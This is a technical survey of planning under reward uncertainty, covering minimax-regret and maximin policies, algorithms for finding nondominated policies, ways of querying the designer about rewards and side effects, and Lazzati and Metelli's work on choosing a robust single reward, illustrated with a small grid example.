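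The optimal policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément's example has one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it takes the first action with probability x, its worst-case return is min(x, 1 − x) / (1 − γ). This is highest at x = 1/2 and falls to 0 if the agent always takes the same action.

The agent can't try an action and learn from its reward, because the model lets a policy react to past states and actions but not to past rewards. An agent that saw its rewards could choose its first action by a coin toss and then stay with whichever action is rewarded, for an expected return of 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). This advantage disappears if R also contains every mixture of the two rewards, as a polytope would, because both actions might then give a reward of 1/2 and the agent would have nothing to find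 out. In any case, a designer who can't write down the true reward usually can't show it to the agent step by step either.

The optimal policy may also depend on where the agent starts, which never happens when the reward is known. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and only the first step counts. In A, one action gives a reward of 1 − t and the other gives −1, where t is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. In B, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. An agent that always starts in B should take the safe action. But if it is equally likely to start in A or B, it should take the risky action in B half the time, because high values of t lower its reward in A but raise the risky action's reward in B. This raises its guaranteed expected return from 0 to 1/4.

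For a convex R, Grand-Clément also shows that the maximin return equals the lowest optimal return across the rewards in R. However, an ordinary planner given this least favourable reward may not return a robust policy. In the example with two actions, that reward is 1/2 for either action, so always taking the first action is as good under it as tossing a coin, but lowers the worst-case return to 0.

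### Why minimax regret is harder

With a finite list of rewards, minimax regret is no harder than maximin. We first solve an ordinary Markov decision process for each candidate to find its best return V(rᵢ), and then

minimise δ subject to V(rᵢ) − d · rᵢ ≤ δ for every i, and d in D.

For the two original rewards in the grid, this program returns the mixture of 10 per cent straight and 90 per cent middle, with a regret of 1.8.

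Minimax regret becomes harder to compute than maximin when inequalities describe the possible rewards. We can picture an adversary who chooses the reward to make the agent's policy look as bad as possible. Under maximin, the adversary minimises d · r, a linear function of r, over the rewards in R. Under minimax regret, the adversary chooses both a reward r and a rival policy g to maximise r · g − r · d, which multiplies two unknowns together. Because V(r) is convex in r, this amounts to maximising a convex function over a polytope. The maximum lies at a corner, but a search that keeps moving uphill can get stuck at the wrong corner, and there may be far too many corners to check. If 50 reward entries each have their own upper and lower bound, R has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion.

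Dynamic programming, the usual way to break such problems into steps, doesn't help either. Regan and Boutilier point out that it would give the adversary too much power by letting it set a new reward at each stage.

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) credits Huan Xu and Shie Mannor with a 2009 proof that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. A particular problem may still be much easier if only a few of the corners matter.

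### Constraint generation

The first algorithm of Regan and Boutilier relies on exactly this. It keeps a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward and a rival policy, and extends the list only when it has to:

1. Find the policy f that minimises the largest regret over the pairs on the list, and call that regret δ. (This is the linear program for a finite list.)
2. Search all of R for the reward and rival that give f the largest regret.
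3. If that regret equals δ, stop, because f is optimal.
4. Otherwise, add the new pair to the list and go back to step 1.

In the grid, suppose the list starts with the harmless reward and its best policy, the straight route. Step 1 picks the straight route, with δ = 0. Step 2 finds that the straight route's regret is 9 when c = 5, with the outer route as the rival. After this reward and its rival are added to the list, step 1 returns a mixture of 10 per cent straight and 90 per cent middle, with δ = 1.8. Step 2 then finds no regret above 1.8 for any penalty from 0 to 5, so the algorithm stops after two rounds.

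The algorithm is also useful if we stop it early, because each round gives a lower and an upper bound on the minimax regret. Step 1 considers only some of the adversary's options, so δ is never above the true minimax regret. The regret from step 2 is the largest regret of an actual policy, so it is never below the true value. After one round in the grid, we would know that the minimax regret is between 0 and 9. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

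Only step 2 is difficult. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each pair of state and action has one such variable, which is 1 if the rival takes that action in that state. Other constraints make the rival's value in each state equal the value of the action it takes. The program can be solved exactly only for small problems, and most of their tests used ten states and five actions.

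They also try dropping the requirement that these variables be 0 or 1. The rival's value is then wrong, but the resulting reward is still in R, and solving an ordinary Markov decision process for that reward gives a valid rival. The minimax regret computed this way was off by well under 10 per cent on average, and the error of the relaxed step 2 didn't grow with the number of states. However, the algorithm may stop too early, with a δ that is only a lower bound.

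### Policies that could be optimal

The adversary's rival policy is always optimal for some reward in R. Researchers call such policies nondominated, though decision theorists use the word slightly differently. If R contains only the harmless and the harmful reward, the middle route is nondominated in the decision theorists' sense, because no other policy dominates it, but it is optimal for neither reward. If R allows all penalties from 0 to 5, the straight, middle and outer routes are each optimal for part of the range.

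If we know all the nondominated policies, step 2 is easy. For each one, a small linear program finds the reward in R that gives it the greatest advantage over f, and the largest of these advantages is the regret of f. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random problems with three to seven states and five actions, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version. Xu and Mannor's earlier linear program, which handles all the nondominated policies at once, took more than 100 seconds when there were over 1,000 of them.

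Regan and Boutilier designed an algorithm called πWitness to find these policies. It starts a list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward. For each policy on the list, it tries every change of a single action in a single state and uses a linear program to look for a reward under which the changed policy beats everything on the list. If there is one, πWitness solves the decision process for that reward and adds the best policy to the list. They prove that such a reward exists whenever the list is incomplete, so the search can't end before the list is complete.

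The number of states mattered much less than the number of unknown quantities in the reward. When the reward was a sum of one term for each of two yes-or-no features of the state, giving four unknowns, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. With the number of states fixed at 64, the averages were as follows.

| Unknowns in the reward | Nondominated policies | Run time of πWitness |
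|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

This is good for a designer who is unsure about only a few numbers, such as the penalty of a patch, but bad for one who is unsure about every cell separately.

A partial list of policies may be enough. Suppose that for every reward in R, the best policy on the list falls short of the true best by at most ε. Then the computed minimax regret is at most ε too low, and the resulting policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the minimum. With 256 states and six unknowns, a list of 500 policies brought the relative error below 2 per cent. Finding those policies took under two hours, and each regret computation afterwards took less than half a second.

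πWitness doesn't tell its user how large ε is. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, repair this with some geometry. Each policy on the list is the best one listed in some region of R, and the shortfall is convex within that region, so it is largest at one of the region's corners. Their new algorithm checks all the corners, adds the best policy for the worst one, and repeats. At every point it knows ε exactly. In tests with 128 states, ε fell to well under 1 per cent of its starting value after 500 policies.

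*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) uses the same picture to find the nondominated policies faster. Ng and Russell's condition for a policy to be optimal directly gives the boundaries of the region of rewards for which it is optimal. The algorithm crosses each boundary, solves the decision process for a reward on the other side, and repeats this until it has covered every region. The linear programs in πWitness grow with the list of policies, but the work at a boundary doesn't, so the total time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. Oh and Kim report that their algorithm was faster by orders of magnitude.

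A quicker alternative to πWitness follows random straight lines through R and records the regions they cross. On problems with 64 states, four unknowns and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it came within 5 per cent of the minimax regret in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness. It collected about 730 policies, ten times as many as πWitness needed, because it doesn't look for the useful ones first. The hardness result still applies to every algorithm of this kind. There can be as many nondominated policies as deterministic policies, and the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states.

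### The same game with an expert

Maximin has another route to large problems, through the theory of games. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, consider an agent that can watch an expert but doesn't know the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, that the weights are nonnegative, and that they add up to one. The nonnegative weights mean that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad but not how much each matters. With μ(ψ) for the policy's expected discounted feature counts and μ_E for the expert's, the agent wants

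max over ψ ( min over w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E) ).

This objective is the smallest improvement over a reference policy, here the expert. It also defines a zero-sum game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the weights. Solving the full game by linear programming is infeasible because its table has a column for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire instead use a method for repeated games that avoids building the table. It starts with equal weights. In each round, it plans for the current weighted reward, counts the features that the resulting policy collects, and lowers the weights of those on which the policy does well compared with the expert. The next round's plan therefore puts more emphasis on features that earlier policies neglected. At the end, the agent draws one of the policies at random and follows it throughout.

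Each round requires only an ordinary planner, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of k, the number of features. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the number of rounds. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which tries to match the expert's feature counts, has a bound on rounds proportional to k ln k, which would grow 300-fold.

An agent that matches the expert also copies the expert's faults. Suppose the expert in the grid picks the straight or outer route by coin toss. The middle route has fewer steps and fewer patch entries than the expert's average, so an agent that knows both are bad can do better than the expert without knowing the size of either penalty. Syed and Schapire prove that their policy does at least as well as the expert, apart from an error that shrinks with more rounds and more demonstrations. At least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee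 by itself, but we can't tell which without the true weights. If there is no expert, setting μ_E to zero turns the method into plain maximin.

An expert can also help by narrowing R. Suppose R is the feasible set of a demonstrator who is within ε of optimal, meaning the rewards under which that claim holds. Kim and colleagues' short list of inequalities describes this set, so a linear program again gives the maximin policy over it. But this policy gains little in the demonstrator's own environment, because no policy can beat the demonstrator by more than ε under any reward in R. If ε is zero, the demonstrator's policy is already a maximin policy there.

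The declared ε can change which route maximin picks. If someone walks the middle route in the grid, an ε of 0 limits the penalty c to between 1 and 4. The worst-case return is then −4 for the straight route and 2 for each of the others, so no route has a better worst case than the one the walker took. An ε of 2 rules out no value of c, and maximin picks the outer route, which the walker avoided. Maximin over a feasible set is more useful when the agent moves to a different environment, where it has no demonstrations to copy.

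### Asking the designer

The set R limits how good a policy any algorithm can find, and asking the designer questions may be the easiest way to shrink it. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which are yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for some state and action is at least b. An interviewer can also avoid numbers by asking whether the designer would prefer a guaranteed outcome or a gamble between a better one and a worse one.

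In the grid, two questions to the designer considerably reduce the largest regret, which starts at 1.8. The designer first says whether the penalty is at least 2.5, the middle of its range, and then whether it is at least the middle of the remaining range.

| Answers | Remaining range of c | Minimax regret | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 5 | 1.8 | 10% straight, 90% middle |
| No | 0 to 2.5 | 1.2 | 40% straight, 60% middle |
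| Yes | 2.5 to 5 | 0.6 | 60% middle, 40% outer |
| No, no | 0 to 1.25 | 0.4 | 80% straight, 20% middle |
| No, yes | 1.25 to 2.5 | 0 | Middle |
| Yes, no | 2.5 to 3.75 | 0 | Middle |
| Yes, yes | 3.75 to 5 | 0.2 | 20% middle, 80% outer |

In two of the four cases, the agent can prove its policy is optimal even though it still doesn't know the penalty. It could learn more about the reward by asking further questions, but the answers wouldn't change what it does.

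When many rewards are unknown, the agent has to decide which one to ask about. A simple rule is to choose the reward with the widest range of possible values. Regan and Boutilier's better rule multiplies each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, visits the reward's state and takes its action. A reward that neither policy collects can't cause the current regret, so a question about it would be wasted.

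The two rules were compared on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The better rule brought the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. At the end, the reward ranges still had 68 per cent of their original total width. The obvious rule had cut them to 16 per cent but reduced the regret more slowly.

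The other test concerned a computing centre that divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. It has 90 states and 10 actions, so 900 rewards. When minimax-regret policies guided the questions, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12 per cent of the state-action pairs. Questions guided by maximin policies covered 68 per cent. In the random problems, questions guided by regret also led to better worst-case returns than questions guided by maximin, except at the start. So even a designer who cares about the worst return has a reason to compute minimax regret.

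Still, a hundred questions about a problem with ten states is a lot to ask of a person. Structure in the reward reduces the number needed. Regan and Boutilier tested a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The problem has about 3,000 state-action pairs, but its reward has only 12 unknown numbers because it is a sum of a few terms, which cover finishing the task, making progress, delay and the intrusiveness of each prompt. About 60 questions were enough to find the optimal policy, and about 12 cut the bound on regret to a fifth of its starting value.

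Those figures depend on updating the list of nondominated policies during the interview. Each answer rules out some rewards, so some policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. The program drops these policies and uses the ten seconds or so before the next answer to add new ones. With a fixed list, the bound took almost 35 questions to fall to a fifth of its starting value and stalled at about 18 per cent after 40. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, develop further rules for choosing questions when the reward is a sum of separate terms.

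In all of these tests, a program that knew the true reward answered every question correctly. People make mistakes, and one wrong answer permanently removes the true reward from R. The regret would still fall to zero, but this would no longer prove that the policy is optimal. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

Asking the designer about actions may work better than asking about numbers, depending on the goal. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) compares bound queries with advice, in which the user looks at the agent's current policy and says which action would be best in some state. In random problems with 20 to 50 states, bound queries were much better at lowering the largest regret over R, but advice was better at lowering the regret under the reward the user had in mind. Bound queries therefore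 suit a designer who needs a guarantee, while advice may suit one who mainly wants good behaviour soon.

It also helped to compute a new policy after each piece of advice. When the user commented on the whole policy at once, they gave 17 pieces of advice on average, but fewer than ten pieces given one at a time led to lower regret. The exception was a diamond-shaped network in which every shortest path passes through one state of unknown reward. There, the rules for choosing a state rarely selected one off the current path, and it was better for the user to give all the advice at once and say which outcome each action was aiming for.

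### Asking about side effects

Sometimes the designer knows the goal but has forgotten to say what the agent must leave alone. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to switch something off in another room. The shortest way crosses a clean carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening doors. Some features of the world are known to be free to change, and others are known to be forbidden. The robot treats the rest as forbidden until the designer says they may be changed. This adds only one kind of constraint to the usual linear program: d(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a forbidden or unknown feature has changed.

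The resulting policy is safe but may be very roundabout, and the robot can ask about at most k features to improve it. Many features aren't worth asking about. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first plans as if the robot were allowed to change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the plan changes. It then forbids changing various combinations of these features and plans again, repeating until the plans change no new features. In the example, this leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes. A third box and another door drop out because no optimal plan would change them.

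The robot chooses among the remaining questions by comparing their regret. If a given set of features is in fact free to change, a question's regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one. The robot picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret across these possible sets.

As an example, suppose that entering the grid's patch carries no penalty but the agent needs permission for each of its cells. Without any permission, the agent takes the outer route, which returns 2. Permission for (2,1) opens the middle route, which returns 6, and permission for (2,2) opens a route along row 2, which returns 4. No other single permission helps, since the straight route needs three. Now suppose the agent may ask about only one cell. If it asks about (2,1), the worst case is that only (2,2) is allowed, so it gets 2 when it could have got 4, a loss of 2. If it asks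 about (2,2), the worst case is that only (2,1) is allowed, so it gets 2 when it could have got 6, a loss of 4. It should therefore ask about (2,1), which has the smaller worst-case loss.

There may be no safe policy unless the user gives some permission. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, describes how to choose questions for finding a safe policy, or proving that none exists, while bothering the user as little as possible.

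Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, derive their questions from the reward the designer wrote. In their framework, Expectation Alignment, the designer wants the agent to reach some states and avoid others, and writes a reward that would achieve this if the world were as the designer believes. If the agent knows those beliefs, it can infer that only states that no optimal policy visits in the designer's imagined world can be forbidden, and only states that every optimal policy visits there can be required.

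Another linear program, now using the real transition model, searches for a policy that respects both lists and adds up any violations that can't be avoided. The agent asks about the states with violations, updates the lists and tries again. In gridworlds of up to 12 by 12 cells, this took between 1 and 15 questions on average and less than four minutes. Zhang and colleagues' method, with questions about two features at a time, solved none of these problems within half an hour. The comparison is rather unfavorable to that method, since Sreedharan and Mechergui declared every feature unknown, and the method's running time can grow exponentially with the number of relevant features.

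The two methods also stop for different reasons. Suppose the designer of the grid believes that the patch cells are walls. No optimal policy in that world enters them, so they may all be forbidden. The outer route avoids them and reaches the goal, so Sreedharan and Mechergui's program accepts it without asking anything and gets a return of 2. The program does not use the reward once its lists are complete. Zhang and colleagues' agent would ask about (2,1) and, if the designer had no objection, get a return of 6.

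## Which single reward function should be given to a planner?

The algorithms in the previous section return a policy, but most planning software takes one reward function and returns a policy that is optimal for it. A designer may want to keep using such a planner, or may need a reward for some other purpose. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows how to choose this reward instead of taking an arbitrary compatible one, and finds that the best choice can be a reward that is certainly not the true one.

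In the grid example, suppose the designer knows that the patch penalty is either 0 or 5 but has to give the planner one number. Given 0, the planner returns the straight route, whose largest regret is 9. Given 5, it returns the outer route, whose largest regret is 6. Given any number strictly between 1 and 4, it returns the middle route, whose regret is never above 2. A penalty of 2.5 therefore leads to a plan with a smaller largest regret than either possible true value does, even though the designer knows 2.5 is wrong.

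### A loss for each use of the reward

Lazzati and Metelli describe a problem by its feedback and its application. The feedback determines the reward set R. The application is whatever somebody wants to do with the reward. It comes with a set X of things to choose from and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad the choice x would be if r were the true reward. The robust choice is the x that achieves

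min over x in X of ( max over r in R of L(r, x) ).

| Application | What is chosen | Loss if r is the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A policy | Best return under r minus the policy's return |
| Imitating somebody | A policy | Gap between the two returns under r |
| Comparing two policies | A number | Gap between the number and the true difference in return |
| Learning a reward for later | A reward | A distance between that reward and r |

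In the first row, the robust choice is the minimax regret policy. The robust reward choice is what we get when X consists of rewards instead, and the loss then has to measure what happens when somebody uses r̂ although r is true. For planning, with V(r) for the best possible return under r, the loss is

L(r, r̂) = V(r) − (the lowest return under r of any policy that is optimal for r̂).

When several policies tie, the formula uses the lowest return among them because the planner may choose any of them. A penalty of exactly 1 is therefore a bad choice in the grid, since the straight and middle routes tie at that penalty and the planner may choose the straight one.

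### Centre, radius and diameter

If we treat the loss as a distance, the robust choice of reward is the Chebyshev centre of R, the point whose greatest distance from any member of R is smallest. That distance is the radius of R, and it is the largest error this choice can have. An arbitrary reward from R could have an error as large as the diameter, the greatest distance between two members, because the chosen reward and the true reward could be the two members farthest apart.

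Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. This person may always drive fast, or only when late. If the driver has plenty of time, one candidate reward predicts 100 km/h and the other 50, so relying on either risks an error of 50. The centre, a reward that predicts 75, lies outside the set of candidates but is off by only 25 whichever candidate is right. Whether 75 is a useful prediction depends on the loss, and somebody who only wants to know whether the driver will obey the limit should not use it.

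The centre can lie outside the set even if the set includes every mixture of its rewards. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions. One reward gives them 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Planning with either reward risks a loss of 1, while a reward that makes the third action the only best one limits the loss to 0.5. Adding all mixtures of the two rewards to the set doesn't bring the centre inside. A mixture with weight t on the first reward gives the actions t, 1 − t and 0.5. Since t and 1 − t can't both be below 0.5, the third action is never the only best one.

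The same thing can happen when the aim is only to get each entry of the reward roughly right. One example is the set containing the rewards (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) and all their mixtures, with the loss defined as the largest error in any entry. Each entry ranges from −1 to 1, so the centre is (0, 0, 0), with a radius of 1. The centre is outside the set, because the entries of every reward in the set add up to at least 1.

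If the loss is a metric, using the centre can reduce the worst error by at most half. The diameter of R is the distance between the two rewards in R that are furthest apart. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the sum of their distances from any reward r̂. Neither distance exceeds the worst error of r̂, so that error is at least half the diameter. The driver example reaches this limit.

With Euclidean distance between rewards, the gain may be smaller. The radius of an equilateral triangle is 58 per cent of its side, and a theorem Heinrich Jung proved in 1901 implies that the radius of R never exceeds about 71 per cent of its diameter. The reduction is therefore between 29 and 50 per cent. These figures compare the best choice with the worst arbitrary one, so a program that picks a reward near the middle of R may already have most of the benefit.

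### Why planning can gain more than half

The planning loss is not a metric. In the grid, with penalties of 0 and 5 as the candidates, the radius is 2, which is 78 per cent less than the diameter of 9. The loss violates the triangle inequality. A planner given 0 has a regret of 9 when the truth is 5. But a planner given 0 has a regret of 3 when the truth is 2.5, and a planner given 2.5 has a regret of 1 when the truth is 5, which adds up to only 4. The loss isn't symmetric either, since a planner given 5 has a regret of 6 when the truth is 0.

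The radius can be zero even when the diameter is large. If an optimal demonstrator walks the middle route, the penalty c must be between 1 and 4 inclusive, and a planner given c = 2.5 has no regret whichever of these values is true. But the straight and middle routes tie at c = 1, so a planner given that value may return the straight route. If the true penalty is 4, its regret is then 6.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this gap can be as large as possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of H steps, regret cannot exceed H. They construct a case in which the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator has a diameter of H and a radius of 0. The set contains a constant reward, for which every policy is optimal, so a planner given this reward may return a policy that earns 0 where the demonstrator earns H. A planner given a reward for which only the demonstrator's policy is optimal avoids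 this loss completely.

If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the designer can write such a reward by assigning 1 to that action and 0 to all others. Planning with this reward is a roundabout way of copying the demonstrator, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. It is more useful as a warning that a compatible reward can be worthless if it leaves too many policies tied.

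### How much disagreement is acceptable?

Skalse and colleagues use a stricter test of the evidence. They model an application as a function that turns a reward into an output, such as an optimal policy, and require every reward compatible with the evidence to give the same output. The evidence in the grid example fails this test because the harmless reward leads to the straight route and the harmful one leads to the outer route. It would fail even if the two routes differed by only a thousandth of a point.

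Lazzati and Metelli instead ask whether some choice keeps the regret within a stated tolerance for every reward in R. The middle route passes this test if the tolerance is at least 2. In the later version of their paper, they compare the two tests on a problem with one step and three actions. One reward gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 1 − δ, 1 and 0. No action is best under both rewards, so the strict test fails however small δ is, even though the first action's regret is never more than δ.

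They add that an equal mixture of the first two actions would be even better, but this is a slip because that mixture would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the second action with probability δ/(1 + δ) and loses δ/(1 + δ) under either reward. If δ is 0.1, both are about 0.09.

Their test is still more lenient than the strict one when the tolerance is zero, although they treat the two as equivalent in that case. For penalties from 1 to 4, the middle route is always optimal, so it passes their test with zero tolerance. But at both ends of that range another route ties with it, which changes the set of optimal policies, so the strict test fails if the output is that set.

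One advantage of the strict test is that a designer can apply it to a kind of data before collecting any. Skalse and colleagues group together reward functions that the data can't distinguish, then separately group those that are equivalent for the application. The data suffice if every group in the first grouping fits inside a group in the second. The same method can be used to rank sources of data. It also shows that ambiguity carries over from one calculation to the next. For example, if the long-run values of actions are too ambiguous for some purpose, so is anything that a program computes from them. The radius can be computed only for a particular reward set, but it gives the size of the possible loss.

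If the radius is larger than the designer can accept, they can collect more feedback or make stronger assumptions about the feedback they have. If a demonstrator walks the middle route and is allowed to fall short of the optimum by 2, every penalty remains possible, so the radius is 2. Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal lowers the radius to 0, but that radius is useless if the assumption is false and the true reward lies outside the set.

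To choose new feedback, Lazzati and Metelli suggest picking the source whose least helpful answer reduces the radius most. Suppose the penalty may be anything from 0 to 5 and the designer can answer one question about it. Asking whether the penalty is at least 1 is better than asking whether it is at least 2.5, because the radius is still 2 if the answer to the 2.5 question is no. If the penalty is below 1, the straight route is optimal and the radius is 0. If it is at least 1, the middle route has a regret of at most 1.

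### Rob-ReL

No single algorithm finds the robust choice for every application. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm Rob-ReL, short for "Robustness for Reward Learning", handles one of them: estimating how much better one policy is than another under the true reward. It accepts demonstrations with a declared shortfall and comparisons between trajectories. It also accepts comparisons between whole policies, for which an expert might watch videos of two drivers and say who drives better. It has four steps:

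1. Estimate the occupancy measures of the policies from recorded trajectories, by counting how often each action occurs in each state at each step.
2. Explore the demonstrators' environments to estimate their transition models. The program needs these to work out how far a demonstrator falls short of the best return under any proposed reward.
3. Find the smallest and largest values, m and M, of (d₁ − d₂) · r over all the rewards r that fit the feedback.
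4. Output the midpoint, (m + M)/2, and report (M − m)/2 as the largest possible error.

If the true value lies between m and M, an answer x may be too high by as much as x − m or too low by as much as M − x. The larger of these two errors is smallest at the midpoint, where they are equal. In the grid, the straight route's return minus the outer route's is 6 − 3c, which ranges from −9 at c = 5 to 6 at c = 0. Rob-ReL would give −1.5, with an error of at most 7.5.

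Step 3 involves two convex optimisation problems, since the difference in return is linear in the reward and each piece of feedback gives a convex constraint. The program solves them by alternating between two small updates. The first changes the reward to lower the difference (or raise it, when looking for M), and the second increases the penalty for any constraint that the current reward violates.

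The first version of the paper also returns a reward, the average of the two rewards that produce m and M. This average gives the midpoint of m and M, and it belongs to the reward set because the set is convex. So for this application the set always contains a centre, and the error falls by exactly half.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the bound on the number of trajectories grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 32. The proof also assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint with some margin. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the standard case of a perfectly optimal demonstrator, whose declared shortfall is zero, because satisfying that constraint with a margin would require the demonstrator to do better than the optimum.

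### The road simulation

The only experiment is a small simulation of a three-lane road. Each place on the road contains a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. The agent takes five steps, and at each one it can steer left, steer right or try to keep its lane, but where it ends up is partly random. A simulated person called Alice values the ball at 0.7, the square at 0.1 and the triangle at 0.2. Rob-ReL has to estimate the difference in return, under Alice's values, between always steering right and always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

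The program received six pieces of feedback consistent with Alice's values: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. After 1,200 iterations, it found that the difference must lie between −0.62 and 1.02. It returned the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. If it had used an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback, the error could have been as large as 1.64.

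This is a weak guarantee. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. Answering "no difference" every time would give an error of at most 1.02 on the same evidence, which is not much worse than the midpoint's 0.82. The midpoint's actual error was only 0.19, but one set of values on one road can't show how often it comes this close. The reduction from 1.64 to 0.82 isn't an experimental finding, since a midpoint always halves the range. Lazzati and Metelli present the simulation as an illustration. They gave the program the exact occupancy measures and transition models, so it tests the optimisation and not the estimation from data.

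### When to choose a policy instead

A designer who needs one policy for one known environment can skip the reward and choose the policy directly. This can lower the largest expected regret, because a policy can randomise. In the grid, going straight 10 per cent of the time and taking the middle route 90 per cent of the time lowers it from 2 to 1.8, but no reward makes this mixture the only optimal policy. The mixture's return is a weighted average of the two routes' returns, so it can be optimal only if both routes are. Both are optimal at a penalty of 1, but a planner given this penalty could also go straight every time.

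The difference between 1.8 and 2 is small, but the gap can be large in other problems. Suppose an agent has to choose one of ten paths. Nine return 1 and one returns 0, but the agent doesn't know which one is bad. If a planner returns a single path, the regret is 1 if that path is the bad one. An agent that picks a path at random has an expected regret of 0.1, whichever path is bad.

Some planners add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, and return a unique randomised policy for each reward. With a bonus of weight β, the reward β log π(a | s) makes such a planner return π, as long as π gives every action some probability. A designer could get very close to the 10/90 mixture this way. But that reward only restates the policy. It contains no information about the patch and would be useless in a different grid.

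Lazzati and Metelli show that choosing a reward and planning with it can do as well as choosing a policy directly if there is some reward whose optimal policies are all robust choices. They also point out that several imitation methods already choose a policy without first choosing a reward. These methods look for a policy whose occupancy measure is as close as possible to the expert's, which limits the worst loss over a whole class of rewards.

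### When a reward is worth having

The main reason to choose a reward is to reuse it. The middle route is a list of moves for one grid, whereas a planner can use a patch penalty in any grid. A reward also helps when we don't yet know what it will evaluate. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of judging a trajectory that will only appear later. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, so preparing an answer for each is infeasible, but a single reward can score any of them. If the grid's penalty is between 0 and 5, a planner can use any value between 1 and 4, but the best value for scoring trajectories is 2.5. The score is then off by at most 2.5 for each patch cell the trajectory enters.

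A reward function that is good for comparing policies may be bad for planning. In the road simulation, the averaged reward was about 0.62 for the ball, 0.48 for the square and 0.02 for the triangle. It gave a fair estimate of the difference between the two policies. But it was far higher for the square than for the triangle, while Alice values the triangle twice as much as the square. An agent that planned with this reward would steer towards the square when it should choose the triangle.

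A single reward can be a robust choice for two applications. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that two separate rewards are required, because a reward chosen for one application can't do better on the other than that application's own robust choice, but it can do equally well. Suppose a second grid of the same size has a single patch cell, at (2,0). The straight route returns 8 − c, and a detour through row 1 returns 6. With candidate penalties of 0 and 5, the straight route's regret can reach 3 and the detour's can reach 2, so the detour is the robust choice. A planner takes the detour if the penalty it is given is above 2. A penalty of 3 is therefore a robust choice in both grids, while 1.5 is a robust choice only in the first.

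When only two routes compete, a penalty of 2.5 always leads to the robust one. Suppose one route enters n more patch cells than the other but saves k steps. Taking it has a regret of up to 5n − k, and avoiding it has a regret of up to k. It is the better choice when k is greater than 2.5n, which is exactly when a planner given 2.5 would take it. The rule can fail with three or more options. In the earlier example with three actions, the average of the two rewards gives every action 0.5, so a planner may return any of them. (Averaging over the whole reward set, as Lazzati and Metelli do with their reward centroids, is another way to obtain a single reward.)

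The second grid also shows that the same error in a reward can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. The loss after a move to a new environment depends on how sensitive the optimal policy there is to errors in the reward (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). That paper tries to address this problem when the designer can list the transition models the agent may face. Its method first gathers data under every model on the list, until it can estimate how much more each could reveal. It then repeatedly queries the model with the worst bound on the loss. The theory requires a long first phase, but a much shorter one was enough in the experiments.

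## What changes when probabilities are attached to the candidate rewards?

The robust choices so far needed only a set of candidates. If the designer can also say how likely each candidate is, choosing a single reward becomes much easier, because the mean of the candidates will do. With V(r) for the best possible return under r, a policy with occupancy measure d has an expected regret of

E[ V(r) − d · r ] = E[ V(r) ] − d · E[ r ].

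The first term on the right doesn't depend on d, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one with the highest d · E[r]. An ordinary planner can find this policy from the mean reward. The argument requires a known transition model and a finite mean. Lazzati and Metelli show that it also holds when the agent must keep some cost within a budget, since a budget only removes policies from the comparison. With or without a budget, finding the policy takes one run of a planner, whereas minimising the largest regret is NP-hard.

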